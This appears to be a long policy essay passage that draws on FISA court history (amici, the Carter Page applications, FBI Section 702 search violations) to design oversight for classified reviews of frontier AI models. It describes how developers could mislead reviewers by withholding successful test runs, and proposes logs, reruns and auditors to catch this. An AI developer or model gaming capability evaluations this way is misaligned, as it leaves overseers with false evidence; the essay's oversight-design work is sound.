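Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a different reform, the *FISA Accountability and Extension Act of 2026*, which would change who chooses the amici but give them no new powers. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each propose at least six people, with the consent of the minority leader in their chamber, and the judges would choose at least eight from the two lists. The court would no longer be free to choose its own critics, but congressional leaders could exclude people they disliked.

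The bill could also leave the court with no amici. Every sitting amicus would lose the post as soon as the first list arrived. If the Senate sent six names and the House sent none, the judges could not choose the required eight. The bill would have kept Section 702 in force until April 2032, but Section 702 lapsed in June.

Grassley's bill would also let certain congressional leaders and their staff watch the court's proceedings in full. The 2024 law gave them a right to attend, but the Justice Department's rules bar observers from taking notes and exclude them from parts of a hearing. Observers with full access could judge whether amici get a fair chance to argue, but could not argue themselves.

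The usual objections to stronger amici are delay and leaks. Delay is a serious problem for ordinary applications, which take about a week. The court received 257 of them in 2025 and could hardly hear a full argument on each. Delay matters less in cases that affect many people for a year. In the 2025 renewal, the government filed 77 days before the old certifications expired, so the surveillance continued while the amici wrote their brief. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance of an individual target and then apply to the court within seven days.

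Every extra person who knows a secret adds some risk of a leak, but an amicus joins a large number of officials, analysts and contractors who already know about a programme. Snowden, who revealed the phone-records programme, was a contractor and had no part in reviewing it. The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep the panel small and make its members work in secure rooms, but it does little to justify reviewing a major programme without anyone to argue against it.

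### Special advocates in Britain

Unlike an American amicus, a British special advocate must represent the interests of the person shut out of the hearing. The advocate is a security-cleared barrister who sees the secret evidence. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a system in which a man facing deportation on security grounds could not properly contest the secret case against him.

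Once special advocates have read the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person whose interests they represent without permission. If the government claims that a suspect attended a meeting in Leeds, the advocate may be unable to ask the suspect where they were that day. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. Two years later, special advocates complained that they had no practical way to call their own evidence.

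A developer could be in a similar position under the classified American framework if officials withhold the transcripts behind a finding. A cleared advocate could read the transcripts but might not recognise a mistake without help from the developer's engineers. The advocate should therefore be allowed to ask those engineers approved questions, such as whether the model could have read a password from a particular kind of file.

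### A technical challenger for AI

Most of the important disputes in an AI review would be about tests rather than statutes, so the opponent should be a technical challenger, a small team of security-cleared engineers with a lawyer available when needed. It could also serve as the second team proposed earlier, which tries to overturn a clean result, but with a right to see the evidence and be heard.

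#### Appointment

A fixed rule should determine when the review body needs a challenger, because letting the body decide case by case would repeat the weakness of the 2015 scheme. The rule could require one before any finding that would let a developer release a significantly more capable model, and before any restriction based on evidence the developer cannot see. Minor updates could go ahead without one.

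Goitein's complaint about former officials also applies to AI. If every challenger needed experience of testing frontier models, most would come from the developers, the agencies or a few evaluators. The body could instead require each team, rather than each member, to have the necessary skills, so that an engineer who used to work for a developer might be paired with an academic security researcher who had never worked in the industry. Appointing challengers for a single fixed term would also help, since a challenger hoping for reappointment might avoid annoying the people who decide it.

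#### Whom the challenger opposes

AI review has no single target whose interests an advocate can represent, so the challenger could instead oppose the conclusion the body is likely to reach. If a developer claims that its model cannot break into a small company's network, the challenger would argue that it can. The challenger would also argue against an agency that uses a classified test to conclude that a model is dangerous, though this matters less when the developer can see all the evidence and speak for itself.

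Reviewers who know that the challenger must object may stop taking the objections seriously. The challenger should therefore submit both the strongest case against the conclusion and a private estimate of the chance that the conclusion is wrong. For example, the challenger might argue forcefully that the model only needs more time, while putting that chance at 20 per cent. After enough findings, the body could check whether about one in five of those given a 20 per cent estimate turned out to be wrong.

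The challenger must also be free to raise any issue. If the body had asked only whether the testers' prompts were good enough, a challenger working under the 2024 restriction could not have mentioned the two-hour limit.

#### Its own testing budget

An amicus can make a legal argument from legal research alone, but a technical challenger often has to run an experiment. In the example at the start of this section, the challenger could read the transcripts, notice that the model was still making progress, and rerun the test with a limit of six hours instead of two. More of the budget should go to changed tests like this than to exact repeats.

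The number of test runs the challenger needs depends on how rare a success it wants to detect. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of independent runs, the challenger needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). At a 1 per cent success rate, it needs 299 runs. Ten copies of the model could finish 59 six-hour runs in about a day and a half, so preparing the test would probably take longer than running it.

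The body should set the challenger's budget before the challenger has expressed a view, and the first team should have no veto over how the challenger spends it. The extra access increases security risk, particularly if the challenger can retrain the model, so the challenger should work in the same protected environment as the reviewers, with the same logs and expiring accounts.

Time is a tighter constraint than money. In the 2025 renewal, the amici had three weeks to write their brief. In a 30-day review, a challenger that waited for the reviewers' draft would have few days left, so it should get access on the first day and prepare its tests while the reviewers work. It could then have a week to respond to the draft.

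#### The right to a recorded dissent

If the challenger still disagrees at the end of the review, the dissent should go into the secret record unedited, and the reviewers should have to answer it in writing. The public finding could include a short version, such as "the challenger disagreed because the model succeeded when given more time". That would let customers and legislators know what the dispute was about without giving an attacker the method.

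The challenger should also be able to ask for a fresh panel when it has a specific reason, such as a successful run or a demonstrable flaw in the test. Requiring a specific reason would stop the challenger from delaying every release by arguing that no test can prove a model safe. The constitutional obstacle to appeals by amici comes from limits on federal courts, so it need not prevent an appeal within an administrative body.

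Finally, the record should show who first raised each argument and whether it changed the finding. FISA court judges may know how often amici persuaded them, but outsiders have to guess from redacted opinions and press releases. An AI body could publish a yearly count of the challenges it received, the findings it changed as a result and the dissents it overruled. If no challenge changed a finding for several years, the body could look at errors discovered later to find out whether its first teams were very good or its challengers were not trying hard enough.

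## Auditing the evidence the reviewer was given

A challenger can rerun a test but otherwise reads the same file as the reviewers, and the developer supplies most of that file. If the developer ran the five-machine test 40 times and handed over only 20 failures, the file would be misleading even though every transcript in it was genuine. The FISA court had a similar problem in 2016 and 2017, when it four times approved surveillance of Carter Page, an American.

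### The Carter Page applications

In July 2016 the FBI began investigating whether people connected to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, including Page, were coordinating with Russia's efforts to interfere in the election. To put Page under surveillance, the FBI had to show probable cause that he was a Russian agent, and in August its lawyers thought they needed more evidence. On 19 September the investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The investigators went back to the lawyers the same day. The court approved the surveillance in October and renewed it three times, with a different judge each time, so it lasted about 11 months.

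The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) later examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. Its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) lists 17 significant errors and omissions. Seven were in the first application and carried over into every renewal, and the other ten appeared in the renewals.

Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An employee there judged that he had been candid. The FBI used some of the same dealings as evidence against him without telling the court that he had reported them. It also quoted remarks he made to an informant that seemed to support its theory, but left out his denials. For example, it omitted his statement that he had "literally never met" the campaign manager, Paul Manafort. Steele's reports had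 described Page as Manafort's go-between with Russia.

The applications also said that Steele's earlier information had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The FBI agent who handled Steele told DOJ OIG that he would not have approved that description, because most of the information was uncorroborated and prosecutors had never used it in a criminal case. The procedure required the investigators to check the description with him, but they had not. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted important parts of the reports. The last two renewals mentioned the interview only to say that the source was "truthful and cooperative", which made it sound as if he had confirmed the reports.

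These applications had received more scrutiny than usual, and several senior Justice Department officials had read the first one. The extra scrutiny did little good because they were all reading the same incomplete account. Persistent questions helped more. One department lawyer kept asking who had paid for Steele's research, which led to a footnote in the application about the research's probable political purpose. Another asked whether Page had worked with the other agency, but dropped the question when an FBI agent replied that the relationship was "outside scope".

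DOJ OIG found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias or improper motives had influenced the decisions to open the investigation or to seek the surveillance. Peter Strzok, an official involved in opening the investigation, had sent messages hostile to Trump, but his supervisor made the decision after discussions with other officials. DOJ OIG also found no such evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who prepared the applications, though it considered their explanations unsatisfactory. The lack of evidence does not prove that bias played no part. The misconduct finding also does not cover an FBI lawyer who altered an email before the last renewal, whom DOJ OIG reported to the Attorney General and the FBI director.

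DOJ OIG suggested that the agents may have substituted their own judgement of what mattered for the court's. A developer could make the same mistake without meaning to deceive, for instance by leaving out a successful run that its engineers considered a fluke.

DOJ OIG declined to guess whether the judges would have decided differently with the full facts. But the Justice Department conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020).

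### How the FBI checks its facts

The FBI already had a procedure meant to prevent such errors, the Woods Procedures, which it introduced in 2001 after the court raised concerns about mistakes in 75 applications. The agent on the case must compile a file with a document to support every factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor then each sign a form confirming that they checked the statements against the file. For a renewal, the agent must check the old statements again.

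The procedure checks each statement in the application against supporting documents, so it can miss facts that the application leaves out. If the application states that Page met a Russian intelligence officer, a record of the meeting is enough to support the statement. Nothing in the procedure leads the checker to the other agency's record that Page had reported the meeting. The checker can discover an omission only if the missing fact is in a document that the agent has put in the file. The procedure also doesn't test whether an informant told the truth, only whether the application reports the informant's words accurately.

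After the Page review, Inspector General Michael Horowitz examined whether other applications had similar problems. His auditors visited eight FBI offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the 29 applications and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or weak support in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 problems per application.

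FBI lawyers then checked the applications themselves. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports a final count of 209 errors across 27 of the 29 applications. In another 209 cases, the file lacked proper support for a statement, but the FBI later found that support elsewhere. An FBI inventory also showed that at least 183 files were missing or incomplete, out of more than 7,000 applications since 2015.

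The Justice Department classified only four of the 209 errors as material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | Left out that the target had made certain remarks to provoke the police |
| Departs from the source document | 93 | Said the target had returned from a country of concern, when the document named one on another continent |
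| Wrong date | 42 | Dated a review of records to November instead of July |
| Typing error | 38 | Quoted "I'll be ready" as "will be ready" |
| No supporting document found | 17 | Said an informant had heard something from the target's relative |
| Wrong source named | 15 | Credited social media with information from an informant |

The department replied that none of the errors, including the four material ones, had undermined the court's findings of probable cause. The FBI added that the first 14 applications it rechecked contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it had flagged 64 and judged one to be material. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the court had approved 29 baseless requests, because an error such as a misspelled name does not weaken the case that someone is a spy.

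But the applicant was deciding which of its own mistakes mattered. FBI field staff dismissed 30 problems that department lawyers later classified as errors, at least one of them material. The FBI's public statement in July 2020 gave misspellings and slightly wrong dates as examples of the non-material errors, although most of them were more substantial. The audit was also not designed to find missing facts, which had caused much of the harm in the Page case. The low count of material errors is therefore good evidence about the facts included in the applications, but much weaker evidence about what was omitted.

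### What a sample can find

If a share *p* of all files has a serious fault and an auditor picks *n* files at random, the chance of picking at least one faulty file is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 5 per cent of files are faulty, an audit of five files has only about a 23 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.95⁵), so a clean result is very weak evidence that the files are sound. With 29 files the chance rises to about 77 per cent.

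DOJ OIG selected its 29 applications to cover different offices and types of case, not at random, so the results do not provide an error rate for the whole FBI. Other evidence suggests that the problem was widespread. The FBI and the Justice Department had themselves checked 42 applications from the same eight offices and found about 390 problems in 39 of them.

The formula also assumes that the auditor will recognise every fault in the files they read. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one in 29 files falls from 77 to about 52 per cent (1 − 0.975²⁹). If the method cannot detect the fault, the chance is zero however many files the auditor reads.

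A larger sample would therefore not have solved the FBI's problem. Department lawyers were already checking at least one application a year in each of 25 to 30 offices, or at least 125 over five years. A random sample of that size would almost certainly include a fault found in 5 per cent of files. But these lawyers, too, were looking for documents to support the statements in the application. According to Horowitz, they also told each office in advance which application they would check, giving staff time to find anything missing from the file.

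### The court's response

In December 2019 the FISA court ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications accurate and complete. It appointed David Kris as amicus to assess the answer, and he considered the FBI's plans insufficient. In March 2020 the court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* identified missing facts as the most common fault in the Page applications and one of the most serious.

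The court began requiring two signed statements. The Justice Department lawyer must state that, to the best of their knowledge, the application fairly reflects all information that might reasonably cast doubt on it. The FBI official who swears to the application must attest that the department's lawyers have received all such information. The court also barred anyone under disciplinary or criminal review over their surveillance applications from working on new ones.

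In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*, Horowitz (2019) told the Senate that the FBI's request form should draw out evidence against the request. The FBI revised the form, but the FISA Court was not convinced that the new questions would do this, because they did little more than remind agents to mention facts that weakened their request. It ordered the government to find out whether the form had led agents to include information they would otherwise have left out.

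In May 2020 the department began addressing the blind spot with "completeness reviews", in which its lawyers look for facts that the FBI knew but left out of an application. The reviews take a lot of time, so they cover only a sample of applications. Kris had advised making the selection unpredictable, so that agents would prepare every application as though someone might review it. The department also planned to stop giving offices advance notice of its ordinary accuracy checks. Since July 2021 the agent who knows the case, rather than a supervisor at headquarters, has usually sworn to the application.

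These changes address the right problem, and officials told DOJ OIG in 2021 that the completeness reviews had already proved useful. But DOJ OIG thought the new rules still gave supervisors too little guidance on what to check. It also recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent of the investigation verify the file, because agents who believe in a case may see support for it that is not there.

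### Why the inspector general found the faults

The court credited the inspector general with most of what it learned about the Page applications. The inspector general had far more time than the judges, and his staff could read the FBI's internal messages and interview the agent who had handled Steele. The judges saw mainly what the government chose to submit. A judge could have asked whether Page had worked with another agency, but the answer would probably have come from the same FBI team that had told the department's lawyer the matter was "outside scope".

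Even so, his report came more than three years after the first application, long after the surveillance had ended. The case was also a major political controversy, and an inspector general probably would not have put so much work into four applications about somebody unknown. He could not compel two witnesses from outside the department to talk, and the president can dismiss him.

An AI review body would need an auditor with similar access, who should not wait for a scandal to use it. The auditor could inspect a few cases every year, including some that nobody has complained about.

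### A complete file for an AI evaluation

A developer can produce a misleading file without faking anything. Suppose its model succeeds in 10 per cent of runs. A batch of 20 runs has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no successes. If the developer runs four batches, the chance that at least one contains no successes rises to about 40 per cent. The developer could submit that batch and describe the others as trials to get the test working, and its engineers might believe this.

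#### A log of every run

The testing software should number each run when it starts and send the record straight to the review body. A run that the developer abandoned would then leave either a record or a visible gap. Sending the record directly matters because an intermediary can alter it, as happened before the last Page renewal. The FBI supervisor who had to swear to the renewal application asked for a definite answer on whether Page had been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer added the words "not a source" to the agency's email and forwarded it to the supervisor, who relied on it.

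A developer sometimes has a good reason to leave a run out of the score, such as a crash of the test network. It should still submit the transcript and explain why it abandoned the run, and the reviewers should decide whether to count it. To catch runs made outside the official software, an auditor could compare the log with the developer's computing records. If the log lists 20 runs of two hours each, the records should show about 40 hours, and the developer would need to explain a total of 80.

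The EU's code of practice already gives officials some of this material. Signatories' reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples alone are a weak check because they have only a 23 per cent chance of including a fault that affects 5 per cent of runs. Officials can also learn little about missing runs from the samples if the developer draws them only from the runs it has chosen to report. The American framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes any request for logs.

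#### Contrary results and signed statements

The court's doubts about the FBI's form suggest that a general duty to disclose unhelpful results would not be enough. The review body should ask specific questions. Did the model reach the fifth machine in any run by any team? Has any outside evaluator obtained a higher score? Does anyone who worked on the test disagree with the conclusion?

The duty should continue after the developer submits its file. In the Page case, the evidence became weaker between applications, but the investigators did not reassess it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A finding that a model cannot cross the network might depend on nobody having given the model better hacking tools.

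Someone should sign for the evidence a reviewer is given, but a vague statement can be true and still mislead. In November 2020 the Justice Department told the FISA Court that the FBI had accounted for all of its accuracy files. It did not say that FBI offices had found at least 179 of them missing or incomplete and had to rebuild them. An AI developer should therefore state how many test runs it started, finished, abandoned and submitted. The engineer who ran the tests should sign for the log, because an executive who knows only what colleagues have passed on can sign a false statement in good faith. A senior executive should sign for the submission as a whole.

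#### Random reruns

Once the developer has signed, the body should repeat a few of the reported tests, chosen at random and without notice. If the developer reports no successes but the true success rate is 10 per cent, 20 new runs will produce at least one success about 88 per cent of the time. A rerun can expose selective reporting even if the reviewers never find the missing transcripts. One success would be a good reason to ask for the full log, though it would not prove dishonesty, because the developer may have seen no successes by chance.

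#### A channel for staff

The engineers who ran the tests may know about results that no document in the file mentions. In the Page case, Steele's handler could have corrected the description of Steele's record in a few minutes if the investigators had asked him. Reviewers should be able to contact anyone named in the log, not only the people the developer puts forward.

Staff also need a way to approach the body directly. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on catastrophic risk and report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an engineer might be able to report a selective set of results as a violation. A closed body would also need a channel that can lawfully receive classified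 material and trade secrets, because the employees who know most about a secret test could otherwise be the least able to report a problem with it.

#### A separate auditor

Someone other than the reviewers should also check whether their evidence was complete. Reviewers who have approved a model on incomplete evidence have a reason not to look for what they missed. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A similar organisation could check a closed review body's work if the organisation's staff had the necessary clearances.

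This auditor should draw its sample from the developer's own systems rather than the file given to the reviewers. It might pick 59 runs at random from the computing records and check whether the reviewers received each one. If the developer had withheld 5 per cent of its runs, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Anyone who started from the submitted file, as the FBI's checkers did, could match every statement to a transcript and still miss the withheld runs.

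## Turning findings into consequences

When an auditor discovers that test runs were withheld, somebody still has to act on the finding. Secret review makes that harder because bad publicity, the easiest sanction to impose, is mostly unavailable. The FISA court, also a closed body, has repeatedly found the same kind of fault in its long history of dealing with the FBI over Section 702.

### FBI searches for Americans' messages

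Section 702 let agencies target only foreigners abroad, but those foreigners also write to Americans. FBI staff could search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Each search had to be meant to retrieve foreign intelligence and reasonably designed to do so, and staff needed specific facts suggesting that it would succeed.

From about 2016, the Justice Department lawyers who check these searches saw violations rise sharply. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) says the lawyers blamed many of the violations on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules. Staff could also search many names in one batch, so one mistake could produce many improper searches. According to EPIC (2022), FBI and Justice Department lawyers often disagreed about basic definitions,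 and poor communication between them delayed reports of violations to the court.

In 2018 the court found that the FBI's rules, as staff applied them, broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The next year the FBI changed its software to make staff record a justification for each search about an American, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. The court repeatedly expressed concern but continued to approve the programme. Goitein (2026) lists protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress among the people whose messages the government searched for without a proper basis.

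In 2018 Congress set a stricter rule of its own, requiring the FBI to get a warrant before reading Section 702 material about Americans in a subset of criminal investigations. Goitein told the Senate that the bureau never complied in the six years the rule was in force. The rule worked only if the FBI applied for a warrant, much as the American AI framework works only if developers come forward with their models. In 2024 Congress replaced the rule with a ban, with limited exceptions, on searches made solely to find evidence of a crime.

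The court may have kept approving the programme because its strongest remedy was to reject the yearly rules, which could have cut off intelligence on a very large number of foreign targets because some FBI employees had searched carelessly. A judge who is unwilling to do that has to rely on orders, reports and warnings, and an agency that knows this can delay fixing the problem.

### The fall in reported searches

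The number of searches eventually fell a long way. Goitein gives the figures up to 2024. The 2025 figure, which covers the year to the end of November, comes from an FBI letter to Congress reported by The Record.

| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches included Section 702 data unless staff opted out |
| 2022 | 204,090, or 119,383 counting each search term once | Staff had to opt in |
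| 2023 | 57,094 | Staff faced growing penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law required prior approval and an audit of every search |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The letter gave no explanation for the rise |

The 2025 figure is 87 per cent lower than in 2023 but about a third higher than in 2024. The intelligence director's yearly report calls the change from 2024 a slight increase, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

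Employees also became more careful in their searches. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, puts compliance since the 2024 law at 98.9 per cent. If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 broke the rules. Officials report every violation to the court and Congress, and the employee involved immediately loses access to the raw data until a review is complete.

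The inspector general's October 2025 review broadly supports this picture. It found that the FBI had carried out all the search reforms in the 2024 law and no longer appeared to be making widespread improper searches. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. But the review covered only one year under the new law, and the inspector general declined to conclude that the problem was over. Several witnesses also shared the worry of PCLOB's staff that the FBI now ran too few searches.

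### Searches that nobody counted

The 98.9 per cent figure covers only searches that the FBI identified as being about Americans and that the Justice Department then reviewed. Goitein argues that it leaves out an important category, the use of a filter tool that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target. FBI staff could pick a name from the list and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it kept no count and presumably did not apply the rules on approval and written reasons.

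The Justice Department told the court in September 2024 that it was examining the tool. It later decided that using the tool this way counted as searching, but said it had no access to historical data. So nobody outside the government knows how many such searches there were, and the government may not know either.

Even a modest number of uncounted searches could change the compliance rate. Suppose staff made 1,000 uncounted searches in a year with 7,413 counted ones, and half of the uncounted ones were improper. The true compliance rate would be about 93 per cent, with roughly 580 violations instead of the 80 or so calculated from the official figure.

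The problem persisted in 2026. According to *Senators*, which summarises an article in *WIRED*, the filters the court criticised in its 17 March ruling let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires. The court still approved another year of surveillance. Its opinion remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether these are the same filters the department reported in 2024.

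Wyden told colleagues that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal. By 16 April he was citing press reports that it was appealing, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The government can legitimately appeal a ruling it thinks is wrong, but the surveillance statute allowed collection to continue during an appeal even when the court had found a defect, so the government lost little by delaying.

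### What brought the numbers down

The largest fall in searches followed a change in the FBI's software. In 2021, an employee who looked up a name in the FBI's systems also searched the Section 702 data unless they opted out, and some probably searched it without thinking about it. After the FBI reversed that default, the yearly total of searches fell by 94 per cent. About 98 per cent of the decline between 2021 and 2024 came before Congress passed the 2024 law.

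The FBI would probably not have changed the setting on its own. The inspector general reports that the FBI made its 2021 and 2022 reforms in response to court orders and pressure from the department's leadership, and the court was acting on violations that the department's lawyers had found. The lawyers, the court and the leadership were all necessary, but a remedy that worked still came about five years after the first signs of trouble.

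Publicity played a smaller part. The FBI resisted disclosing its totals for years, and the figure of 3.4 million came out only in 2022. The reforms were already under way by then, so publication cannot have started them, but it may well have helped sustain them, since a relapse would now show up in the next year's report.

The effect of the 2024 law is the hardest to judge. Reported searches fell by 90 per cent that year, and witnesses told the inspector general that the law was part of the reason violations fell. Goitein finds it highly implausible that the law's few new requirements caused such a large fall in searches, because much of the law only confirmed what the FBI was already doing. She suggests that uncounted filter searches explain some of the fall. Fear of punishment could also explain some of it. Her argument about the size of the effect is persuasive, but she overlooks one benefit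 of the law, that the FBI can no longer quietly drop the practices it confirmed.

The FBI's internal audit office shows how easily an agency can weaken a reform it controls. The Attorney General had the office created in 2020, but it consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told its staff that it would fold the office into another division and abolish the post of the office's head, who resigned the next month. In a separate summary, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that the FBI also considered letting non-lawyer supervisors approve some searches, which the 2024 law permits. The bureau decided against it for the time being.

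An AI review body could copy the software change. If it found that a developer's engineers had been running tests without logging them, it could order the developer to change the testing software so that no test could start without a log. This would be quicker than training the engineers and easier to check than a promise to log every test.

### An expiry date as a sanction

Congress had a stronger tool than any of these. Section 702 had an expiry date, so the programme would end unless its supporters won a vote to renew it.

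The deadline gave critics some leverage in the spring of 2026. At the end of April Congress extended the programme by 45 days, and The Intercept (2026) reports that Wyden, who wanted a shorter extension, obtained a concession. This was a letter in which the committee leaders asked, unsuccessfully, for the March opinion to be published. The letter was a poor concession for 45 more days of surveillance, and a clause making the extension depend on publication would have been much stronger.

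On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension before leaving for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day, though not mainly because of the court's ruling. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. An expiry date gives legislators a chance to impose a sanction, but they may use it for reasons that have little to do with the reviewer's findings.

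The lapse also had no immediate effect on collection. Under the law that created Section 702, existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire, and the court had approved a year of surveillance in March. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service explains that communications companies must still comply until then. The court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses, and the companies keep their protection from lawsuits.

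After that date the sanction would be severe, because the government would generally have to show probable cause separately for each target of surveillance that Section 702 used to cover. The government had an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, while the court decided 257 ordinary applications that year. Many of those targets would not meet the standard, and the court could not process the rest. On 6 June the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees had already asked the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, to have the agencies identify other methods of collection and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

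Section 702 was still lapsed in early December 2026. The intelligence director, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA had written to Congress in November asking it to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress has to pass. More than 25 civil society groups objected to doing this without a proper debate and asked that searches about Americans require a warrant. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to act before the newly elected Congress took over. Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. It was still unsettled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

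The designer of an AI scheme with an expiry date should look closely at the transition clause. A new model can be out of date in 278 days, so a sanction delayed that long would have little effect on it. The clause could end all powers immediately, except that reviews already under way could finish within 30 days.

#### Members of Congress in the courtroom

Legislators can use a deadline well only if they know what the reviewer found. The Justice Department's limits on congressional observers at the FISA court, including the ban on taking notes, protect secrets but make attendance much less useful. A senator might hear the government assure a judge in March that a filter tool is under control. When the vote came in June, the senator would have to rely on memory for the exact promise and would have no notes to show a colleague or staff expert who had missed the hearing. Members have a firmer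 right to information when the FBI searches for their own messages, because the 2024 law requires the bureau to promptly notify the affected member and congressional leaders.

An AI review body could let one cleared engineer from each party's committee staff watch all its proceedings and keep notes in the committee's secure room. The engineers would have no vote. Their notes would let the committee compare what a developer or agency said in one review with what it said in the next.

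### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The classified AI framework has no publicly known expiry date, and the order behind it gives officials no power to block a release. Officials still took two of the world's most capable models off the market within days of the order.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 widely in the second week of June 2026. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which only a few organisations could use because of fears about its cyber abilities. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic took the models offline for all users, probably because it could not quickly establish each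 user's nationality.

The company said that the directive did not specify the national security concern. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department did not immediately comment. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that, two days later, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities. The public learned the government's reason from an unnamed official after the event. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*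 (2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 from 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and Mythos 5 later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*).

Officials had one good argument for using export control, which was that it worked within a day. A month-long review is too slow when a model already in public use has a dangerous flaw. But export control was poorly suited to the danger, because a directive about foreign nationals would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 and stopped a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from repairing it. The directive also had no published standard, so the next developer could not learn from the case what to avoid.

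OpenAI faced a milder intervention that month. It limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and no formal order is publicly known. The White House later refused to disclose the messages clearing trusted partners. They begin on 25 June, which would fit a limited release like this one, though nothing public connects them to a particular model. A request is easier and faster to make than an order, and it leaves the developer some control. But a company may not feel free to refuse when a competitor has just lost its best products for 19 days.

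The two cases suggest that the government can still block models under a voluntary scheme. In both, officials acted without a defined power. A developer might therefore be better off under a law that lets officials delay a release but limits how long and for what reasons.

### Six limits on the power to act

The table lists six such limits. Most have a precedent in the surveillance system or in the events of June 2026, and the precedent usually shows where the rule needs strengthening.

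| Limit | What happened before | Rule for an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | The FISA court had 30 days to rule on a certification, or 60 if it appointed an amicus, but could extend the deadline | 30 days from working access, with one extension of 14 days |
| Closed list of outcomes | The court could approve the yearly rules or order the government to correct them | Release, release with conditions, vetted customers only, or delay for a fixed time |
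| Written reasons | Anthropic said its directive did not specify the concern | No restriction takes effect without reasons that the developer can read |
| Appeal | Surveillance could continue while the government appealed | A ruling within a week, with the restriction in force meanwhile |
| Notice to Congress | Officials report search violations, but observers in court cannot take notes | The full record goes to a committee with cleared technical staff |
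| Expiry date | Section 702 lapsed, but collection can run for another 278 days | Each restriction ends after 60 days unless an official renews it with new reasons |

A reviewer that can only approve or refuse will hesitate to refuse over a moderate fault, which seems to have been the FISA court's problem. The closed list matters most here, because its two intermediate options let the reviewer act on a finding that a safety filter is weak without keeping the whole product off the market. The list should also exclude informal requests, or at least require officials to record them. Otherwise, officials will use them whenever the formal outcomes are inconvenient.

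Written reasons are harder to provide when the evidence is classified. Officials could give the developer's cleared staff the full reasons and everyone else a summary with the type of danger and the condition for lifting the restriction. If officials had given even a sentence such as "the restriction ends when the company repairs this flaw" in June, Anthropic would have known what to do and its customers would have known roughly how long to wait.

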